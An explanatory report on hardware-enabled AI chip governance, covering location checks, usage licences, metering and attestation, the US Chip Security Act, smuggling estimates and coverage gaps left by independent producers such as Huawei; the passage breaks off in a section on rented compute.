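# On-chip AI governance mechanisms when some accelerators are made outside the coalition

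## On-chip mechanisms, who installs them, and how coverage is measured

An AI accelerator is a processor for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, but Google, AMD, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei, whose line is called Ascend, also design them. Many proposals for governing AI start with accelerators because they are physical goods that few companies can make, and a frontier developer needs tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Some of these proposals would use an on-chip mechanism, which is a function in a chip's hardware or firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the chip) that reports on or limits where or how someone uses the chip. Much of the literature calls this a "hardware-enabled mechanism".

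An on-chip mechanism exists only where the chip's maker has installed it. A group of states can order the makers under their law to install it, and "coalition" here means those states and makers. An independent producer is a maker that the coalition's rules do not bind; Huawei is the largest. An outsider is any state or organisation that is not party to the rules, whether it makes chips or only uses them. The open problem is how much the mechanisms achieve when independent producers keep selling accelerators without them.

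### From design to server rack

Several companies help make each accelerator. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes a sequence in which a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom designs the circuits and a fabrication plant, or foundry, makes them in silicon. The foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan, produces the logic die, which does the arithmetic. Other firms supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data to the processor quickly. Packaging joins the logic die and the memory. In TSMC's process, CoWoS, they sit side by side on a thin slice of silicon, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Server builders such as Super Micro and Dell then fit the packaged chips into machines.

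After that, chips become harder to trace. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a handful of large distributors selling to a diffuse network of small resellers around the world, and they judge that tracing every chip through it on paper is infeasible. Much of the interest in on-chip mechanisms comes from this problem, because the mechanisms might expose diversion, the movement of chips to a place or user that the rules forbid.

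Production is far more concentrated than resale. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, one firm supplies about 86 percent of accelerators, TSMC does roughly 90 percent of the advanced packaging, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron share the HBM market. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, says that monitoring production is feasible because of this concentration, but its notes acknowledge that China has an emerging domestic supply chain.

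The chip's designer makes most of the decisions about a mechanism. Some mechanisms must be built into the circuits from the start. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks spread among the computing circuits, which no one could add to a finished chip. Other mechanisms can be added later as new firmware if the chip already holds a suitable secret key. The designer controls these too, because a modern accelerator will start only with firmware that the designer has signed.

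The foundry, the memory makers and the packager do not need to add anything themselves, but a coalition that governs them can forbid them to serve any designer who leaves the mechanism out. This no longer works against a producer that has found its own foundry, memory and packaging.

### Four kinds of mechanism and their common parts

Location verification is any method of confirming where a chip is after its sale. The method closest to use measures how long the chip takes to reply to signals from servers at known places. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and each server.

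A usage licence is a signed permit that a chip needs to keep running. It expires after a set period or a set amount of computation, and without a new one the chip slows down or stops.

Metering counts a chip's arithmetic operations, memory transfers, and clock cycles. An owner could use the counts to prove how much computation went into training a model, and an inspector could use them to tell AI training from other work.

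Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or state, such as which firmware it is running. The other three mechanisms depend on it, because a location reading or an operation count is of little use unless the recipient knows which chip it came from.

Similar mechanisms are already used outside AI. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that similar hardware keeps unauthorised applications off iPhones and lets Google check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

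All four kinds depend on a secret key inside the chip, firmware that the owner cannot replace, and an outside party that checks the chip's responses. Nvidia describes how these parts work together in Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for owners of data-centre GPUs. A small program on the server requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them with a key whose certificate traces back to Nvidia. A remote Nvidia service compares the signed measurements with reference values recorded when Nvidia built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily, or whenever the owner requests it.

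Each part can fail differently. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that if an owner can read the key and copy it to a second chip, that second chip can sit in a permitted country and answer on behalf of the first. If the owner can load other firmware, the chip will sign false measurements with a genuine key. The checker needs a register of keys and must be willing to act when a chip fails a check or stops responding. A chip that never had a key has no entry in the register and no check to fail, so the mechanism cannot reveal that it exists.

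### What exists in shipped chips

The most systematic survey of readiness is *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term (requiring engineering but no basic research), requiring research and development, or speculative. The ratings for the four kinds of mechanism described above are as follows.

| Mechanism | What shipped chips already have | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
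|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Signing keys and protected processing areas that could support it | Near-term in software; research needed for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Attestation | Commercial services for cloud customers | Near-term on that basis; research needed against states with physical access |
| Metering | Performance counters, meant for debugging | Research needed |
| Usage licences | A commercial relative, Intel On Demand, which unlocks paid processor features | Research needed |

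Location checks have since become a product. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which can verify the identity and location of chips for government audits. The mechanism is fairly weak because it depends on a program that the operator installs, and its attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older Hopper generation, which includes the widely used H100, can report to the service but cannot attest, although Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary location prototype that ran on H100s.

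Metering is further from ready than it looks. The H100 already counts its arithmetic operations and data transfers, but O'Gara and colleagues note that the user can control and reset those counters. They can help find a slow program, but they can't be used to police the person running it. Most security features in commercial chips have the same problem, because their designers wanted to protect a cloud customer's data from other people. A governance mechanism has to hold up against the chip's owner, who has physical access to the device and may have a state laboratory to help.

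Ansari thinks chips need not be perfectly tamper-proof, and that it may be enough for tampering to leave traces an inspector can find. A well-equipped state can open and edit single chips, but doing this to thousands is economically implausible. Ansari sees a greater danger in a state adding a back door during design, packaging or fabrication, which would affect a whole production run. This matters for independent producers because a government with influence over its national chip maker has access to those steps.

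Time is also short. Ansari adopts an earlier estimate that on-chip mechanisms would need 18 months to 4 years of development at leading chip firms, then 4 more years to spread widely. Work that began in April 2026 would therefore lead to wide adoption between late 2031 and spring 2034. A coalition can demand the mechanisms only while chip making is concentrated, which Ansari expects to last until about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one. These are rough scenario dates, not forecasts, but the slower development path would end after the pessimistic date, and growth in independent production is one of the things that would make concentration end sooner.

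### Coverage and its measures

Coverage is the share of the relevant chips, or of their total computing power, that carries a working mechanism. By computing power:

coverage = computing power of chips with a working mechanism ÷ computing power of all relevant chips

A common unit for computing power is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Measured coverage depends heavily on which chips count as relevant. In an invented example, the coalition's makers sell 900,000 accelerators in one year, each with a mechanism and each rated at 2 H100e. An independent producer sells 300,000 without a mechanism, each rated at 0.5 H100e, all in its home country, which buys no other new chips. The world also still runs older chips totaling 4 million H100e, none with a mechanism.

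| Measure | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| New chips, by number | 900,000 ÷ 1,200,000 | 75% |
| New chips, by computing power | 1.8 million ÷ 1.95 million H100e | 92% |
| All chips in use, by computing power | 1.8 million ÷ 5.95 million H100e | 30% |
| New chips in the independent producer's country | 0 ÷ 150,000 H100e | 0% |

All four figures describe the same situation. Supporters of the scheme will quote the 92 percent, and critics can quote either of two less favorable figures.

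The gap between new chips and chips in use is large in practice too. Fleet Intelligence covered "over 100,000 datacenter GPUs" when Nvidia announced it in November. O'Gara and colleagues had already put the typical training scale of a single frontier developer at more than 100,000 H100s, so the tool reached roughly one such developer's worth of chips. They also warn that the pool of chips without mechanisms grows with every year of delay, so they especially value methods that can be retrofitted. A firmware update can raise coverage of the chips in use within months, whereas a new circuit raises it only as owners replace their hardware.

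A chip can have the mechanism and still add nothing to coverage for a while, because the definition counts only working mechanisms. A location check based on signal timing, for example, works only when the chip is running and connected to a network. It cannot locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, and Avellar and Grunewald caution that it would miss diversion in transit.

### Two aims that need different coverage

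How much coverage the coalition needs depends on its aim. One aim is to restrict what a particular actor does with particular chips, for example to keep exported Nvidia accelerators out of a country that is barred from buying them. This is the purpose of the Chip Security Act, an American bill on location checks. Partial coverage can be enough for this aim, because if the exported chips carry the mechanism, the coalition can learn that some have been diverted whether or not Huawei's chips carry one. Avellar and Grunewald count a mechanism as useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion remains possible.

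Independent producers matter to this aim because they can supply substitutes. An actor that loses access to diverted Nvidia chips will try to buy others, and an independent producer with spare capacity can replace some of what it lost. If the producer already sells every chip it can make, there are no extra chips to buy and the restriction has its full effect. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing the producer's output and the limits on it, as coverage alone doesn't show whether there is spare capacity.

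The other aim is to assure everyone that nobody is breaking a common rule, such as a ban on training AI models above a certain size. This matters because, as O'Gara and colleagues explain, a developer or state that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to race ahead too. To provide this assurance, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify international AI agreements, proposes that inspectors follow every new AI chip in scope from fabrication to installation in a controlled facility. Scher and Thiergart (2025) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, but that tracking chips is likely to be more useful between states, where someone might build a secret data centre.

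Under a common rule, the test is whether the uncovered computing power is enough to break the rule, not what percentage is covered. In the invented example, 92 percent of new computing power has a mechanism, and the rest comes to 150,000 H100e. If a forbidden training run needs 100,000 H100e, the scheme fails to give assurance despite its high coverage. If the coalition's makers double their output, coverage rises to 96 percent, but the same 150,000 H100e remain outside and the forbidden run is just as feasible. Better algorithms make the problem worse by reducing the computing power that a given run requires. *How to Catch a GPU* accepts that getting enough chips outside an agreement becomes easier as that requirement falls, but it finds no particular cluster size at which the approach stops working.

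The technology is also least ready for the second aim. Ansari rates metering and hardware off-switches as strong fits for a treaty, but both still need research.

Seven cases give evidence on how much on-chip mechanisms can achieve without full coverage: the Chip Security Act, usage licences, Huawei's production, a dispute over tracking in Nvidia chips sold to China, a design meant for mutually distrustful producers, the chip counts in proposed AI treaties, and the older record of nuclear safeguards. The same three questions apply to each: whether partial coverage still constrains those outside the coalition, whether an independent producer would ever install the mechanism, and, where verification relies on counting chips, how much uncounted production weakens it.

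## The Chip Security Act: location checks on exported American chips

The Chip Security Act is an American bill that would require a way to check that advanced AI chips have not ended up in a forbidden country after export. The United States has restricted sales of its best accelerators to China since 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, explains that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export. The article cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

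Eight members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, lists Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, as lead sponsor and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads a companion bill.

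### What the bill requires

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the current version of the bill, a revised text, in March 2026. The definitions are clearest in an August 2025 draft, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which would have added the bill to an earlier defence act.

The draft identifies chips by their entries on the American export-control list, mainly 3A090, for advanced computing chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. It applies only to products that companies market for AI data centres, so gaming cards are exempt. It also exempts a foundry that makes chips to someone else's design. The duty begins when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country.

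The bill's term for what such a chip must have is a "chip security mechanism", and this need not be on the chip at all. In the August draft it can be any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certification by a company with American headquarters that it still controls all its chips
- ping-based location verification, which times signals between the chip and a trusted server
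- another method that the Secretary of Commerce finds can establish location with significant confidence

The March 2026 text keeps a similar list of methods. Rehman (2026), who supports stricter rules, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that one method is enough and that the Commerce Department decides which. Every exporter could therefore comply while coverage stayed at zero.

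That would matter because audits are easy to prepare for. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. A letter on Sen. Tom Cotton's website describes smugglers who built dummy servers, used hair dryers to loosen the labels on the real ones, and stuck those labels on the dummies to fool auditors.

Under the bill, a diverted chip would keep working. The location check produces a report to BIS, and any penalty falls on people and companies. The August draft does not oblige the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside a set area) or location hardware. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the original bill also put off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

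Most of the changes between May 2025 and March 2026 gave industry more time, as Rehman's comparison of the two versions shows.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First security mechanisms on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
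| Stronger mechanisms, if the assessment supports them | Secretary must require them | Secretary may require them, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030, though the Commerce Department could move faster in both cases. A first version within a year is plausible, since Avellar and Grunewald describe a range of checks that they think governments could put in place in about that time.

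The March 2026 version is stricter than the August 2025 draft in one respect. The draft required a licence holder to report only on obtaining "credible information" that a chip had moved, changed hands or suffered tampering. The March version requires a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. This matters because a smuggled chip is most likely to stop responding. A licence holder could have ignored that under the draft, since a lack of response is not credible information that the chip was moved, transferred or tampered with, but would have to report it under the March version.

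### Its route through Congress, and the argument over feasibility

The committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reported a 42–0 vote, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

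The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House passed its NDAA for 2027 on 22 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators might include in their version, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Rehman, writing on 18 November, expected the final text in December. It was still undecided then whether the Act would be included.

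The sponsors present the bill as a condition for exporting safely. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military. Huizenga's August draft also suggests that the industry could benefit, because better detection of smuggling could let the government relax some controls and approve larger shipments to partner countries.

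The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade groups have also asked for proof that the technology works at global scale before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a catch-22 because nobody can show that a system works worldwide while opponents block its deployment.

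Nvidia's position has changed. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported that in May 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters there was "no evidence" of its chips being smuggled to China. According to the CAIS Action Fund, the company has since called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

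Much of this dispute comes from two meanings of "feasible". Sponsors mean that a chip can report its location. Reuters noted in 2025 that Google already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence now does something similar for its customers. In both cases the owner wants the report to be accurate. The industry's doubt is more convincing when the owner is a smuggler trying to falsify the location, since the check must then rely on something the owner cannot control.

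### How a ping-based check works

Ping-based location verification relies on the speed of light. A ping is a short message sent to get an immediate reply. The check has five steps.

1. A trusted operator sets up "landmark" servers at known places, for example one in Singapore.
2. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. It cannot prepare the reply in advance, because it does not know the number.
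4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip answered.
5. The operator converts the time into a maximum distance and compares that with the chip's declared location.

The conversion is:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a landmark in Singapore. A 10-millisecond reply would therefore rule out Shenzhen.

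Someone determined to evade the check might use a radio or laser link through the air, where signals travel at nearly 300,000 km a second. The reply from Shenzhen would still need 17 milliseconds. A cautious operator would assume this higher speed in every calculation, which raises the 1,000 km limit to 1,500 km.

The method is hard to cheat because no equipment can make a signal travel faster than light. An owner can hold the reply back or send it by a roundabout route, but this only makes the chip look farther away. A fast reply is therefore good evidence of where a chip is, and a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass for one in Singapore. A slow reply might mean smuggling or just a congested network, so a chip that is in Singapore can easily fail to prove it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* contrasts this method with satellite positioning (GPS), which is much more precise but easier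 to falsify.

Ordinary delays also loosen the distance limit. Suppose a chip is 400 km from the landmark, the cable between them is 600 km long, and the chip takes 2 milliseconds to sign. The reply arrives after 8 milliseconds, so the operator can conclude only that the chip is within 800 km. This hardly matters in Singapore, which is far from China. But Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule China out, and signing alone would take longer than that. More landmarks help, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap, but they cannot make up for a slow reply near a border.

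The other weak point is that a smuggler who copies a chip's key to a relay in Singapore can have the relay answer at once while the chip is in China. Without the key, the relay would have to forward the question to the chip, and the detour would delay the answer. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognising each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. The prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

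### The CSET study

*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough assessment of location checks for export control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published it in September 2026. The study judges whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise described how the team compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which included GPS, pings, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

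The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what pings and physical inspections would each cost and how many diverted chips each could be expected to find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. One likely reason is that inspectors must travel to every site, while a network of landmarks can serve more chips at little extra cost. The study still recommends that inspectors follow up leads from pings.

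The result is so sweeping that the ranking is hard to dispute within the model, but it is much weaker evidence of how many chips would stop reaching China. Feldgoise expects the added cost to deter some smugglers but says the exact effect is unknowable. CSET concludes that location checks are affordable, though not cheap, and would help enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs. It also finds that they have "significant shortcomings" that the debate has neglected.

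Location checks cannot identify who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. The ping would be the same in both cases. Someone must also investigate the leads that the checks produce, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as extremely short of resources. If the bureau cannot investigate the suspicious cases it already has, more leads will not help much.

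CSET recommends letting companies choose their method at first, which is consistent with the bill's list of options, but it would accept only methods that meet all four criteria. A company's own certificate, not backed by an inspection or ping, would probably not qualify. CSET also wants a single body to track where each chip should be, even after several resales, and a certified third party to run the landmark servers. A chip designer that ran the servers would have a conflict of interest, because each diverted chip it found would be one it had sold.

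### Which chips the bill would miss

The bill would not cover most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, which leaves about 18 percent in all other countries.

| Location | Share of computing power sold since 2022 | Would the bill apply to similar chips sold in future? |
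|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | Only if someone exports them |
| China | About 10% | Only to American chips that had been exported |
| Other countries | About 18% | Yes, if American-designed |

If future sales follow the same pattern, the bill could cover at most 28 percent of new computing power. The real figure would be lower because Chinese companies make some of China's share.

Leaving out American data centres is a limited weakness in a rule against smuggling, because American courts have jurisdiction over their owners. But a smuggler could still buy chips inside the United States, where the bill requires no mechanism, and secretly ship them abroad. Designers could close this gap by putting the same firmware on every chip they sell, which may be simpler for them than maintaining two versions.

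Chips already in China are harder to address, because the duty arises at export or transfer and someone who has smuggled a chip will not volunteer it for a location check. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, about a third of China's total AI computing power, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

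The range is wide because researchers can count only detected smuggling. Court cases and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum. The true total is twice what investigators have found if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times as much if 90 percent is hidden. Location checks could narrow this uncertainty for future exports, because BIS would at least know how many chips had stopped responding and who had bought them.

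Independent producers are almost entirely beyond the Act's reach. Huizenga's August draft would have allowed the Secretary to apply the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The threat of that rule works on companies that still want American technology or customers, but it offers little leverage over Huawei, which has been under American sanctions since 2019. A Chinese producer also has no reason to install a location check designed to keep chips out of China.

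The same clause would also have let the Secretary waive the bill's requirements altogether if the foreign rule failed and the volume of foreign chips was large enough to undermine the bill's goals. Enough competition from independent producers could therefore have ended the checks on American chips too. Presumably the reasoning is that a mechanism on American chips achieves little, and may reduce sales, once buyers can get good chips without one. The waiver may not survive into law, but it allows for the possibility that partial coverage could stop being worthwhile.

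The omissions also limit the bill's usefulness for chip accounting, which compares chips made with chips declared. The March 2026 text lets the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants to make this compulsory, partly because the records could help verify a future treaty. The records would be a useful start, but they would omit Huawei's chips and chips that never left the United States.

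### What the bill could still do to China's supply

Even with these gaps, the bill could constrain a country outside the coalition. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power, halving the smuggling would cut what China adds in future by about a sixth. The table below applies the same illustrative halving across Epoch AI's full range of smuggling estimates. It holds the rest of China's supply at 1.32 million H100e, as the median estimate implies, and assumes that future additions come from the same mix of sources.

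| Epoch AI estimate | Smuggled H100e | Smuggled share of China's total | Cut in new supply if smuggling halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 18% | 9% |
| Median | 660,000 | 33% | 17% |
| High | 1.6 million | 55% | 27% |

A 17 percent cut would hurt Chinese developers but leave them with most of their supply. The cut would be smaller if buyers could replace the lost chips, which depends mainly on how many more Huawei can make. Opponents argue that tracking itself might push buyers towards Chinese chips.

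How much smuggling the checks would stop depends on the route. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, traces restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia, and the corporate ownership structure behind a $4.6 billion chip importer. Pings work best against the shipments, because a server that was supposed to stay in Malaysia but moves to Shenzhen will either respond too slowly or stop responding. They help little against a misleading ownership structure, because the chips may be where the buyer said they would be.

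The checks also cannot stop the first chips that a smuggler moves, because nothing looks wrong until a chip is installed or overdue for a reply. In the Russian case, smugglers moved 8,000 chips in six months, or about 1,300 a month. If a monthly check had exposed the first batch, and BIS had needed two more months to cut off the supplier, about 4,000 chips, or half the total, would still have got through.

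Those first 4,000 would then have kept running in Russia, because the bill doesn't require any way to switch them off. According to Newsroom America, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Under that bill, an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect.

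## Usage licences: the proposal for chips that stop without a renewed permit

A location check can show that a chip is missing, and a usage licence could stop it from working. A usage licence differs from an export licence, which is a government's permission to ship goods abroad. Several proposals would link the two by making it easier to export chips that need usage licences to run.

### Origins and supporters

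The idea grew out of American export controls. When BIS tightened the controls in October 2023, it invited proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models and suggested that chips with this hardware might be exempt from some restrictions, according to CNAS. Three months later, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed "operating licenses". Every high-performance data-centre chip would contain a security module that stops the chip from working unless it has a current licence from its manufacturer or a regulator. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, another American think tank, proposed a similar scheme in 2024. Later papers call it offline licensing, because the chip can check a licence without a network connection.

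CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department promise chip companies easier exports, possibly including sales to lower-risk customers in China, if they built certain security features into their chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, likewise thought Nvidia might accept licensing in return for sales that the controls would otherwise forbid.

In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga would offer that bargain to allies and neutral countries but not to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat the mechanism. Under the rules of early 2025, a company in a partly restricted country could import up to 1,700 H100s a year without an export licence. Burga would lower the limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of diversion, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features, such as location checks or renewable licences. A smuggler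 who wanted 17,000 ordinary chips would then need 85 front companies instead of 10. The added expense would be minor, since shell companies cost only a few thousand dollars each, but 85 suspicious buyers are harder to hide than 10.

The 1,700-chip limit belonged to the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide system of chip quotas. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding that rule, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight, so Burga's scheme would need to be tied to a different one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that might serve. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. BIS could approve those exports more readily for chips that need usage licences.

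Support for usage licences comes mainly from think tanks, though Foster's planned bill would bring the idea before Congress. The chip industry has already fought the much lighter requirement to check chips' locations. Even Burga opposes making licences compulsory on all exported chips for now, because that could force companies to install commercially unviable mechanisms. CNAS acknowledges a bad precedent in the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency security device with a built-in back door that gave officials access to private data.

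### One licence cycle

Petrie describes how a licence could work on existing chips. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, has its own serial number, and grants a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's calculations). A regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The licensing cycle has five steps.

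1. The chip starts up, confirms that its firmware is genuine, and looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. It permanently records the serial number, so that the owner cannot use the same licence twice, and adds the permitted cycles to a counter.
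4. It runs normally while the counter falls.
5. When the counter reaches zero, it halts and looks for another licence. Without one, it does no further work.

Petrie's sample licence allows a million billion cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under a week.

Short licences let a regulator cut off a chip quickly, but the chip may not be able to record enough of them. The safest way to record used licences is with fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, and Petrie thinks that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If it has 100 and burns one for each licence, licences must last at least 18 days on average to cover a five-year working life. A chip could avoid this limit by generating a random number for each request and accepting only a licence that contains that number. Old licences would then not work, so the chip would not need to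 remember which ones it had used.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses random numbers in this way and moves the check into the chip's circuits. Each of its security blocks has its own counter, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. When the count runs out, the block stops the small piece of circuitry it controls. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5 percent of an H100's area. But each block needs its own licences. If every block renewed twice a day, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need 2 billion licences daily, so the regulator would have to automate almost everything.

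No one appears close to deploying either design. In April 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. Two years later, Ansari still cited a lack of working prototypes. Petrie may still have been right about the programming time, since no law has yet given chip makers a reason to attempt the work.

The nearest thing to a prototype in 2026 covers only the last step, slowing the chip. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated ways to slow an Nvidia A100, mainly by restricting its cache, a store of data close to the processor. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the processing of a user's prompt by up to 80 percent but had almost no effect on writing the answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the writing of the answer instead. A regulator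 who wanted to slow a chip for all uses would therefore need to combine restrictions. The simulations covered only running finished models, so they do not show how much the same restrictions would slow training.

### Where licences reach further than location checks

A regulator cannot reliably switch off a chip in an unknown building with no internet connection. A licence avoids this problem because the chip stops unless it receives permission to continue. Disconnecting a chip easily avoids a location check, but the chip will still stop when its licence expires.

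In the Russian smuggling case, about 4,000 chips would have slipped past monthly location checks. If those chips had also needed monthly licences, they would have stopped within about a month of BIS refusing to renew, unless the smugglers had stockpiled licences. Petrie suggests that regulators could prevent stockpiling by requiring proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. That proof is a form of attestation, so it depends on a secret key in the chip, even though the licence check itself does not.

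The regulator must still find out that a chip has moved. An offline licence is a file, so a front company in Malaysia could apply for licences in the ordinary way and email them to a data centre in Shenzhen. Petrie relies on random inspections to discover such fraud. The regulator could also require a recent location reading before each renewal, so that a chip that stopped responding to pings would soon stop working.

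| Situation | Location check | Usage licence |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggler moves a chip to a forbidden country | Reveals that something is wrong, but the chip keeps working | Stops the chip, if the regulator learns of the move |
| Owner keeps a chip offline in a permitted country | Cannot confirm the location | Works normally |
| Outsider rents a chip in a permitted country | Shows nothing unusual | Lets the regulator refuse renewal, if it knows who the customer is |
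| Outsider uses an independent producer's chip | No effect | No effect |

Licensing would also help with chip accounting, because every covered chip would need its permit renewed under its own identity number. This would give the regulator a running list of the coalition's working chips, though not of anyone else's.

### Chips that outsiders rent

An outsider can use a chip without smuggling it. For example, a company in Beijing can rent computing power over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. TechSpot reported in 2025 that such leasing had become a central way for Chinese companies to use advanced Nvidia hardware legally.

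Individual deals are large. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the British cloud company Nscale has Chinese customers including ByteDance and Tencent. Tencent is to get access to 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia.

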